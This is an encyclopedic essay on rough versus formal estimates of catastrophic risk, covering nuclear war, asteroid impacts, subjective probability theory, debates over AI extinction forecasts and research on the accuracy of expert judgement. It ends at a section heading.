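# Rough Estimates and Formal Analysis of Catastrophic Technological Risks

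## What is a back-of-envelope risk estimate?

A back-of-envelope risk estimate is a quick calculation of how likely a harmful event is, in which at least one important number comes from somebody's judgement. People resort to these estimates when a technology might cause a catastrophe that has never happened, such as a nuclear exchange between two states or the loss of control over an advanced AI system. There are no past cases to count, and no settled theory gives the probability. People usually contrast these estimates with formal analysis, in which analysts use stated rules to derive a risk figure from data, theory or an explicit model, so that somebody else can follow the same rules and reach the same figure.

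In early 1939, Enrico Fermi made a rough estimate of the chance of a nuclear chain reaction. Physicists had just learned that a uranium nucleus splits when it absorbs a neutron. If the split also released neutrons, those could split further nuclei, and a chain reaction (perhaps a bomb) might follow. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in New York, wanted to keep the idea from German scientists and asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to raise this with Fermi. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that he and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask why, and Fermi conceded that there was a "remote possibility" of neutrons and of a chain reaction. When Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that nobody should call such a chance remote "if it means that we may die of it".

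The story is Szilard's recollection, transcribed from tapes made some twenty years later, so the dialogue may be neater than the actual conversation. Fermi did not base his ten per cent on a count of past cases, and nobody had yet done the experiment that would settle the matter. Rabi objected to the word "remote" and to the comfort Fermi took from it, but he did not dispute the number. Szilard remembered that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing the possibility down and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. That March, Szilard and a colleague, Walter Zinn, rented a gram of radium and saw the neutrons in a single afternoon.

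### The vocabulary

Fermi's figure was a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person expects something. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) compares this with the older idea of probability as a frequency, the rate at which an event occurs in repeated observations. A person forms a subjective probability by starting from a prior belief and revising it as evidence comes in. Although the number is personal, the person should still explain the reasons for it so that others can challenge them.

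Events with a one-in-ten chance do happen, so the experiment does not show that Fermi estimated badly. With enough forecasts, one can check a forecaster's calibration, meaning how closely the probabilities they state match how often the events occur. About a tenth of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at ten per cent come true. A single forecast is not enough for this test, which is a problem when the event could happen only once.

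Where past cases exist, the analyst needs a reference class, a set of cases used to estimate the frequency of a new event. A car insurer might use drivers in the same city, then narrow the set by age or type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that no class is clearly correct and that the choice comes down to the analyst's intuition. They borrow an example from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, so a Greek exit looked unique, but a forecaster could have grouped it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Those classes might not give similar frequencies.

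An order-of-magnitude estimate, also called a Fermi estimate, is a quick calculation that aims only to get the right power of ten. Katz (2021), in *Fermi at Trinity*, reconstructs the most famous example. At the first nuclear test, in July 1945, Fermi stood about ten miles from the explosion and dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed. They shifted about two and a half metres, and he estimated the yield at ten thousand tons of TNT. Modern values range from about 21,000 to 25,000 tons. Fermi never explained his calculation, but Katz's reconstruction uses the shift and the length of the blast wave to find the speed of the moving air, and then the energy in the wave, about 1,500 tons. A formula familiar at Los Alamos puts that energy at roughly 15 per cent of the total yield. A detailed machine calculation from the same period would have given about 90,000 tons, which is less accurate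 than Fermi's estimate. Chemists can measure a bomb's yield afterwards from the debris, but no such measurement exists for the probability of a war that did not happen.

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A one per cent chance of losing a million lives has the same expected loss as the certainty of losing ten thousand. This is close to what Rabi had in mind, since whether a ten per cent chance is small depends on what it is a chance of. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, objects to the multiplication in the nuclear case because an unlikely war between states and a likelier but far smaller terrorist attack might have the same expected loss but call for different policies. Both the probability and the size of the harm also need a stated time period, since one per cent a year is a much greater risk than one per cent a century.

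### Three crises in sixty years

Suppose that three crises over 60 years could have led to nuclear war, and that each had a 1 to 10 per cent chance of doing so. That is an average of 0.05 crises a year. Multiplying this rate by 0.01 gives a yearly risk of nuclear war of 0.05 per cent, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives 0.5 per cent.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period | 60 years | Counted |
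| Number of crises | 3 | Counted, once someone has decided what is a crisis |
| Chance that a crisis led to war | 1 to 10% | Judged |
| Yearly risk of nuclear war | 0.05 to 0.5% | Arithmetic |

If the yearly risk stayed constant, a person who lived to 85 would face a total risk of about 4 to 35 per cent. All of that range comes from the third row.

The second row is also less certain than it looks. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who turned to the study of nuclear risk, counts one major crisis in 66 years of nuclear deterrence, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but lists six lesser ones in the two decades before he wrote. His earlier paper, *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), gives a fuller estimate of the same sort, limited to crises over Cuba. Events that could start such a crisis occurred at a rate of 6 per cent a year, a third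 of them led to a major crisis, and a major crisis had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these gives a 0.2 to 1 per cent chance of nuclear use a year. The first two numbers come from three historical episodes, and the last is a judgement informed by what happened in 1962. In *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, Hellman (2012) adds a further step, from first use to full-scale war, and calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out every other cause of war.

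The judged number can vary widely even among people who know the case well. John F. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, looking back after 26 years, put the risk of nuclear war at up to one in a hundred. Both men had helped manage the crisis, though Scouras notes that neither knew the captain of a Soviet submarine had reportedly come close to launching a nuclear torpedo. With one such crisis in 66 years, Kennedy's odds work out at 0.5 to 0.8 per cent a year and Bundy's at no more than about 0.015 per cent. Kennedy did not specify nuclear war, so the two estimates are not quite comparable, but a gap of thirty times or more is hard to attribute to wording.

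One way to narrow such a range is to rule out values that are plainly too high or too low. Hellman does this in *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), a debate with Vinton Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet's basic protocols. He rules out ten per cent a year because the world has gone some 60 years without a nuclear war. He rules out 0.1 per cent a year because we would then expect present policies to last about a thousand years, through ten or so crises on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis, before a catastrophe. That leaves one per cent a year, give or take a factor of three.

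The upper limit is well supported, because at ten per cent a year the chance of getting through 66 years unharmed would be less than one in a thousand. The lower limit is weaker, because it depends on the same judgement about escalation that the method was meant to avoid. Hellman later estimates fifteen Cuba-like crises in a thousand years and thinks it likely that at least one would end in nuclear war. On Bundy's figure, the chance of that is only about 14 per cent, so someone who accepts his figure has no reason to accept the lower limit.

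### From derivation to judgement

The crisis sum lies towards one end of a scale. Risks that researchers can derive almost mechanically lie at the other end, and the best example is a natural hazard, asteroid impact. Asteroids obey well-understood laws of motion, and astronomers have catalogued thousands of them. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) generated five million simulated objects from a model of the asteroid population and followed each one's path for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which gives a chance of four in a billion per object per year. An estimated 22,800 real objects are more than 140 metres across, so the yearly chance of a strike somewhere on Earth is about 9 in 100,000, or one strike every 11,000 years.

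The team calculated the chance of a strike rather than guessing it, but they did have to make other judgments. The figure of 22,800 is an estimate. Astronomers had found 10,502 such objects, and published estimates of how complete the search was ranged from 38 to 55 per cent, so the team took an average. They also inferred size from brightness by assuming, as is conventional, that an asteroid reflects 14 or 15 per cent of sunlight. Three hits is also a small sample, and two or four would have changed the answer to 6 or 12 in 100,000. None of this changes the result by much more than a factor of two, and of the eight estimates since 1941 that the team compares, seven lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. The consequences are far less certain. An object of that size may fall in the ocean and kill nobody, while the largest could cause a mass extinction, and Nugent and colleagues decline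 to average the two.

A calculated probability can also change greatly in a short time. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that on 18 February 2025 the chance of the asteroid 2024 YR4 striking the Earth in December 2032 was 3.1 per cent, the highest the agency had recorded for an object of that size or larger. The next day it was 1.5 per cent, then 0.28, and by the end of the month 0.004. The chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon instead remained at 4.3 per cent until NASA (2026) ruled that out as well. These probabilities changed because astronomers learned more about the asteroid's course, which had stayed the same, so even a calculated probability describes the state of their knowledge. Astronomers had also agreed in advance on a probability that calls for a response. IAWN's *2024 YR4* records that the asteroid crossed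 the International Asteroid Warning Network's notification threshold of one per cent in late January 2025.

Engineering methods fall in the middle of the scale. In a fault tree, engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it, then use tests and operating records to estimate the rate of each failure. Risk studies of reactors and the Space Shuttle use similar methods. Hellman illustrates the reasoning with the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal accident until July 2000, when a tyre burst on runway debris, the burst ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. There were no earlier Concorde crashes to count, but its tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a tank. To estimate the chances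 of a fire and then a crash, an analyst could have borrowed figures from other aircraft and adjusted them for the differences. Hellman thinks such a study might well have grounded the fleet, although this is easier to conclude in hindsight.

The borrowed method works less well for nuclear war. A cooling pump either runs or has failed, whereas crises vary in severity and depend on what a few people decide under pressure. The roughest estimates involve no calculation at all. In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar asked experts for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The survey's report highlighted the mean, 29 per cent, but Scouras complains that it left out the standard deviation of about 26 points, which would have shown how little the experts agreed. He also notes that individual estimates of nuclear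 risk tend to be either 1 per cent or 50 per cent, a sign that intuition on this subject is coarse.

More formal analyses also depend on judgement. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concludes that analysts inevitably make assumptions about how to frame the problem, which models to use, how far to trust the data and what adversaries intend. The study's second volume, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), states that a reliable analysis must describe, in principle completely, all the ways in which the present could lead to the outcome. People must judge whether such a list is complete. The day before the Concorde crash, for example, Air France found cracks in the wings of four of its six Concordes, a possible cause of disaster that a study of tyres and fuel tanks would have missed.

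Beard and colleagues similarly point out that simple models can be clear without being objective. One much-cited estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt is higher than most others because the geological record is open to interpretation. They also found that Hellman selected evidence so as not to appear alarmist. He has since said that he now aims for accuracy instead, and that he prefers fewer inputs because each one can introduce error or unconscious bias. A reader who saw only the final percentage would not know about either choice.

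In his debate with Hellman, Cerf doubts that the percentages are worth having. He argues that luck has averted nuclear use so often that nobody needs a number, and that people can twist numbers to support any conclusion. Hellman answers that even an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten requires both sides to show their reasoning. That is a fair defence of asking Fermi what he meant by "remote", but it doesn't explain what his ten per cent meant when there was nothing to count, how he might have reached a better estimate, or whether a probability of 10, 1 or 0.1 per cent was high enough to act on.

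## What does a probability based on judgement mean?

The theory behind subjective probabilities such as Fermi's ten per cent dates from the 1920s, when Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed it independently. Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926 but died in 1930, a year before it was published. De Finetti had a complete account by April 1928 and, as *The subjective theory* notes, was the first to publish.

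De Finetti later wrote, in capitals, that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". The line is from a 1974 preface, which Wagenmakers reprints in part, with comments, in *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*. De Finetti compared belief in objective probability to belief in phlogiston and witches. In his view, probability describes only a person's uncertainty, even when the matter is already settled. Someone who has never looked up the 2,001st digit of pi can reasonably give a one-in-ten chance that it is a 7, although the digit is fixed and a computer could find it at once. The changing odds for the asteroid 2024 YR4 fit this view well.

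### Bets and sure losses

Ramsey and de Finetti used bets to express a degree of belief as a number. For example, a ticket might pay $100 if any state uses a nuclear weapon in war by 2050. A person who would as readily buy the ticket as sell it for $10 has a subjective probability of 10 per cent. People who don't know whether they will have to buy or sell gain nothing by naming a price higher or lower than they think fair. *On rereading Savage* (2021) compares this to two greedy people sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses.

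These prices have to be consistent with each other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a person believes to degree 0.51 that a statement is true and to degree 0.51 that it is false. That person will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person spends $1.02 to get $1. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book and the beliefs behind it incoherent.

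Few people would make such an obvious mistake, but it is easier to make when the questions are asked separately. Suppose an analyst gives a 10 per cent chance that the next use of a nuclear weapon in war will come by 2050 and a 10 per cent chance that it will come between 2051 and 2100. On another day, the same analyst gives a 15 per cent chance that it will come by 2100. A bookmaker sells the analyst tickets on the first two events for $10 each and buys a ticket on the third from the analyst for $15. Each ticket pays $100 if its event happens.

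| What happens | First ticket | Second ticket | Third ticket | Analyst's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next use comes by 2050 | +$90 | −$10 | −$85 | −$5 |
| Next use comes in 2051–2100 | −$10 | +$90 | −$85 | −$5 |
| No use by 2100 | −$10 | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 |

The analyst loses $5 whatever happens, and could avoid a sure loss only by pricing the third ticket at $20, the sum of the other two prices. This follows from a basic rule of probability, that if two events cannot both happen, the chance of one or the other happening is the sum of their chances. The other basic rules are that no probability is negative and that a logical truth has probability 1. According to the Dutch book theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out rule by rule, if a person's prices break any of these rules, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. In 1955 two mathematicians independently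 proved the converse, which is roughly that prices that obey the rules never allow a sure loss.

It seems better to treat the sure loss as a symptom of incoherence than as the problem itself. Ramsey and de Finetti themselves thought of incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. The analyst has valued the same prospect at both $20 and $15, which is a mistake whether or not anybody exploits it. An incoherent person can refuse to bet, and might even make a sure gain if a careless bookmaker takes the wrong side. With catastrophes, nobody could collect on a ticket that pays out if humanity dies, so we could not infer the buyer's beliefs from its price.

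The American statistician Leonard Savage (1972) derived probabilities from choices between acts, without using a bookmaker. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, he set out seven postulates about these choices and proved that anyone who follows them chooses as if they had a probability for every event and a value for every outcome. Zappia, in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, credits him with showing how to make a compelling case that people should behave as though their beliefs were subjective probabilities.

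Coherence is useful when an estimate has several parts. Someone who accepts Bundy's low odds for the Cuban missile crisis cannot coherently agree with Hellman that fifteen such crises would probably end in nuclear war. But coherence is no help in choosing between Bundy's odds and Kennedy's. As long as each man's probabilities of war and peace add up to 1, no bookmaker could guarantee a profit by betting against him. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that aliens will land next year, and 1 per cent sure that they won't, is coherent too. This is one source of the suspicion among physicists and forensic scientists, reported in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, that subjectivism means "anything goes".

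The theory also assumes that people have a degree of belief for the bets to reveal. This is doubtful for very unlikely events. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, cites a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 per cent. In a follow-up with respondents from the same sample, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. Most respondents may have had no definite expectation until the researchers asked. This is at least as plausible as the alternative, that one of the two formats revealed what they really expected.

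### Made-up numbers

Some of these numbers may not exist until somebody asks for them, but Alexander (2013) argues in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* that people should still produce them. He describes a student at a workshop who refused to say how likely his computer was to break down in a given month, because he would be making the number up. Alexander replies that even an invented 5 per cent carries the information that computers seldom break down in any one month. If the true figure were 20 per cent, the guess would be four times too low but still better than a number picked at random between 0 and 100.

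Alexander admits that this is a low standard, since the real alternative to an invented number is ordinary intuition. His best example is a well-known problem about breast cancer screening. In the usual version, 1 per cent of the women have cancer, and the test detects 80 per cent of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. Of every 1,000 women, 8 with cancer test positive and so do about 95 without it. A woman with a positive result therefore has a 7.8 per cent chance of having cancer, but most doctors answer about 80 per cent. If a doctor has forgotten how common the disease is and guesses 3 per cent, the calculation gives 20 per cent. Even a guess of 10 per cent, ten times too high, gives 48 per cent, which is still closer to the correct figure than the intuitive answer.

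The doctor in this example guesses only one of three inputs and takes the other two from data. The calculation based on three nuclear crises in sixty years also combines a single judged number with counted ones. An estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI may have no measured inputs, in which case the arithmetic can show what the guesses imply but cannot correct errors in them.

People can also be very bad at judging quantities by intuition. Alexander cites an experiment in which people offered about the same amount of money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Someone who writes the numbers down is unlikely to make this kind of hundredfold error. But he also warns that someone who trusts arithmetic alone can conclude that they should give everything they own to a cult for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. Intuition is good for avoiding this mistake, so he recommends using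 both.

Other people can check and dispute an explicit guess more easily than a hunch. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump an even chance of surviving each, which multiplies out to 1.6 per cent. Trump won the nomination. The estimate was poor, but because Silver had published his steps, readers could see where it probably went wrong. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was to ignore the connection between the stages, since a candidate who survives one is probably strong enough to survive the next. If Silver had kept the even chance for the first stage and used 80 per cent for the other five, he would have got 16 per cent.

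Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, took the opposite side five years before Alexander's post. "Numbers should come from numbers", Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*. He accepts that the laws of probability govern all good reasoning, including reasoning that nobody puts into words. But people often can't do the calculation, and their brains have other ways of handling uncertainty that may work better. For example, a baseball player who tried to catch a ball by assigning probabilities to its landing spots would drop it. Yudkowsky also worries that people will give an invented figure the authority of a real calculation. He criticizes a speaker on these grounds for multiplying two invented figures to argue against switching on a particle collider.

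Yudkowsky grants that putting a number on a feeling can expose a contradiction, for example when somebody rates a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts. He does not think it makes the feeling more accurate, since events that people rate at one in a thousand will not happen one time in a thousand just because they chose that number. He would rather stay incoherent than repair his beliefs arbitrarily. For example, a device with a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world would worry him more than one that would do so if God existed, as if the chance that God exists were below one in a billion. Yet he doubts he could make a billion statements as contentious as "There is no God" and be wrong only once.

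The two are closer than their titles suggest, since Yudkowsky thinks that almost any numerical basis is better than a vague feeling. They differ mainly over how good intuition is, and each picks examples that suit his case. Baseball players have caught thousands of balls and learned from every miss, but nobody has had that kind of practice with extinction, and the bird experiment suggests that untrained intuition is barely sensitive to the size of a harm. So there is less reason to prefer intuition to an invented number for catastrophes that have never happened.

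The worry about authority is harder to answer, because a percentage looks the same whether it comes from the orbits of asteroids or from a hunch. titotal asks people to always keep track of which results come from real data and which from made-up numbers. This would solve much of the problem if others kept those labels when they quoted the results. Words are not obviously safer than numbers. Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, points out that reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are both "very unlikely", though nobody thinks they are equally unlikely. Rabi had the same problem when Fermi called a possibility "remote".

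### Reasons that a government can give

Unlike a private person, who may act on a hunch, a government has to justify its decisions to others, and Savage's theory offers little help with this. *A Note on Metastatistics* lists among the shortcomings of this kind of theory that it gives people no way to communicate the reasons for their opinions to one another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this problem central to their case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They hold that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to past cases, by deriving the number from a theory, or by appealing to the forecaster's own judgement.

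Past cases are an excellent guide to coin tosses and a good one to car accidents, where a different choice of data might change the estimate by about 20 per cent. For human extinction from AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. To illustrate how a probability can be derived from theory, they use a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can do so because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel, and the rest of the man's behaviour follows from that. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

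Narayanan and Kapoor call probabilities based on judgement "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster who relies on judgement must still be reasoning from cases or from theory without explaining how, so judgement is not really a separate source of knowledge. They also argue that a good record on ordinary questions, which might lead people to trust an unexplained forecast, does not show skill at forecasting extinction.

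Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument rests on a principle of liberal democracy, that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, but a government that forbids companies to release their AI models openly burdens particular people and owes them reasons, which it can get only from the forecaster. They do not object to such forecasts in academic work, and think the forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

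The three routes are less separate in practice than this suggests. Choosing which past cases to use takes intuition, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that AI's uniqueness is a matter of degree. A government could explain an estimate like Hellman's for Cuba one input at a time, and citizens could reject the input based on judgement and accept the others. The argument is strongest against a number given without its inputs, such as the average answer in a survey of researchers, which Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers should ignore.

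It is less clear what policy should follow when nobody can justify a number. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, and should choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied under the essay that the risk could also be high, and that policies should do some good in that case too. The same reader noticed that the essay predicts that restrictions would probably increase the risk. This is also a forecast about something unprecedented. Narayanan and Kapoor promise to argue for it later, but it will need the same kind of support as the forecasts they reject.

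Narayanan and Kapoor defend the asymmetry in a footnote, arguing that people who cite high estimates carry the burden of proof because they want to restrict others' freedom. This is reasonable, but the presumption against restrictions then comes from a principle about coercion, not from the lack of a reliable probability. People whom a technology puts at risk without their consent could equally ask the government to justify permitting the risk. Nuclear regulators already place the burden on the operator, who has to show that a reactor is safe before running it.

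Knowing nothing about a risk does not tell us its probability. Leaving the risk out of a calculation treats its probability as zero. Alexander says that a person who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50 per cent. But that figure depends on how one divides up the possibilities, because someone who lists extinction, a lesser catastrophe and no catastrophe would by the same reasoning give each a probability of one third. He adds that nobody is really so ignorant, since everyone knows that most technologies have not destroyed the world. An answer that sounds modest can also be badly wrong. titotal imagines a friend who knows little about volcanoes and gives a 5 per cent chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's answer is some 700 times too high. What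 to do without a trustworthy number depends on the decision rule and on the consequences of each possible mistake.

### When one number is not enough

Some thinkers have denied that every uncertainty can be given a numerical probability. In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. John Maynard Keynes argued in the same year that some probabilities have no numerical value and that we cannot always say which of two probabilities is larger. In 1937 he gave the prospect of a European war as an example of an event whose probability we cannot calculate: "We simply do not know." Keynes also distinguished the probability of a conclusion from what he called the weight of the argument, roughly the amount of relevant evidence. More relevant evidence increases the weight even if the probability stays the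 same or falls.

A follower of Savage can answer that people have to choose anyway, and that their choices reveal a probability whether or not they admit to one. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, challenged this in 1961 with an imaginary urn. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and each of four bets pays $100 on certain colours.

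| Bet | Pays $100 on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C because they like to know their chances. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring A to B implies judging red more likely than black. Preferring D to C implies judging black or yellow more likely than red or yellow, and therefore black more likely than red. The choices also violate one of Savage's postulates, the sure-thing principle, under which people should ignore any case in which two options give the same result. A yellow ball loses under both A and B and wins under both C and D, so it should not affect either choice. Ellsberg reported that some thoughtful people, including Savage himself, wished to keep their choices even after thinking the conflict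 through.

One response is to treat these people as mistaken. Another is to let a person hold a range or set of probabilities instead of a single one. The probability of red is then exactly one third, while that of black is anything from 0 to two thirds. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest expected value will value A at $33, B at nothing, C at $33 and D at $67, so both of the popular choices make sense. Such a person is also safe from a Dutch book, because they buy tickets only at or below one price, sell only at or above a higher one, and decline to bet in between. For example, someone who would pay at most 20 cents for a $1 ticket on a statement and at most 30 cents for one on its opposite would spend no more than 50 cents on both and be certain to collect $1.

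Ranges have drawbacks too. Somebody has to judge where they end, so the 1 to 10 per cent chance that a crisis leads to war is as much a judgement as a single figure would be. A range that starts by including every possible opinion may not narrow, however much people learn, because some of those opinions barely change in response to evidence. A range may also be too wide to help anyone choose, which some would regard as an honest result and others as a refusal to answer.

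One can also keep the single number and report separately how much evidence supports it. *A Note on Metastatistics* criticises the subjective theory because it "blends in the same barrel all forms of uncertainty". Alexander accepts the description but sees no fault in it. He gives a 50 per cent chance of heads to a fair coin, to a coin with an unknown bias, and to an unknown process whose results have been arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. He argues that the number describes the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask.

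Readers often see a probability without its authors present, so they may not be able to ask whether it describes a known chance or reflects uncertainty about what the chance is. The difference matters when more evidence could arrive, because that evidence could change the second kind of probability. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and another has an unknown bias, and each starts with a 50 per cent probability of heads. If the first toss of each comes up heads, the fair coin still has a 50 per cent chance of heads on the next toss. If every degree of bias in the second coin seemed equally likely beforehand, its probability of heads is now two thirds, and after three heads in a row it is four fifths.

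In 2018 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser proposed that analysts who report a probability should also describe three aspects of their confidence in it: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much new information might change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of extinction from AI do badly on the first two. The third is the most directly relevant to whether to wait before acting. Astronomers could expect further observations of the asteroid 2024 YR4 to change its estimated odds of impact long before 2032, so there was a good case for making those observations before trying to deflect it. An experiment could also change Fermi's estimate of ten per cent, but nobody could run one to decide between Kennedy's odds and Bundy's.

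## How accurate are judgement-based forecasts?

Nobody can check Kennedy's odds or Bundy's, but psychologists have spent decades checking human judgement in fields where the outcome becomes known. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies comparing clinical and mechanical prediction from the same information, and found that mechanical prediction generally did better. In clinical prediction, someone such as a doctor or an admissions officer considers the facts of a case and forms an opinion. In mechanical prediction, a fixed formula turns the facts into an answer, so anyone who applies it gets the same result.

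*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives a typical example from the University of Oregon. In 1969, psychology professors there rated 111 graduate students who had entered between 1964 and 1967. The admissions committee's earlier ratings correlated 0.19 with the professors' ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This comparison covers only 23 students because the committee had changed its rating scale. A formula that used a test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated 0.38 with the professors' ratings.

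That formula used regression, which finds the weights that best fit past students. When Dawes put the three facts on a common scale and weighted them equally, the correlation rose to 0.48. Even random weights did better than the committee, as long as each fact counted in the right direction. The table shows this result and three similar ones.

| What people had to predict | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
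|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which information to consider but bad at combining it. In one study, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated its overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had recorded did. In another study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, their predictions were correct for 74 per cent of the firms. Predictions based only on the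 ratio of each firm's assets to its liabilities were correct for 80 per cent.

Much larger reviews have since reached similar conclusions. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10 per cent more accurate on average. It was substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis. Grove and Meehl's earlier review of 136 studies, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), found the mechanical method almost always equal or superior to judgement.

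These studies don't show that a formula would beat judgement at estimating the risk of extinction. Researchers could fit and test their formulas because they knew the outcomes for hundreds of students or patients. Dawes recommends equal weights even where nobody can measure the outcome, for example when a department wants students who will have fulfilling careers decades later. But he assumes that people know whether each factor makes the outcome more or less likely, and with new technologies they may not. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk that supporters of those restrictions want to reduce.

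The formulas in the table also have low correlations. A dean dismissed the improvement from 0.2 to 0.4, telling Dawes that "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the dean was assuming the remaining variation in outcomes could be predicted at all. Similarly, a poor forecast of a catastrophe may be due to a poor forecaster or to an event that no method could predict well.

### When intuition deserves trust

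In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when experts can rely on intuition. Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgement, and Klein for his studies of fire commanders who make good decisions in seconds. They agreed that reliable intuition requires a regular environment, in which the cues people notice predict outcomes, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders have both, but Kahneman and Klein thought that long-range political forecasters and stock pickers have neither. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition when these conditions are absent.

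Few forecasts of catastrophe meet both conditions. Engineers who estimate how often a reactor pump will fail come close, because pumps behave regularly and fail often enough for engineers to learn from the failures. Epidemiologists see new outbreaks every year, but never one that kills a tenth of humanity. People who manage nuclear crises get almost useless feedback. A peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis was the more likely outcome by Bundy's estimate and at least an even chance by Kennedy's, so neither man had much reason to change his mind when it happened. Forecasters of an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI have no past cases and no feedback. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls this "an extreme-stakes domain with slow accuracy feedback".

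Forecasting may still be a general skill that people can learn on questions with quick answers and then apply to harder ones. Tetlock's earlier tournaments identified superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on questions such as who would win a foreign election within the next year or two. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought some of them together with experts to forecast the likelihood of human extinction.

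### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

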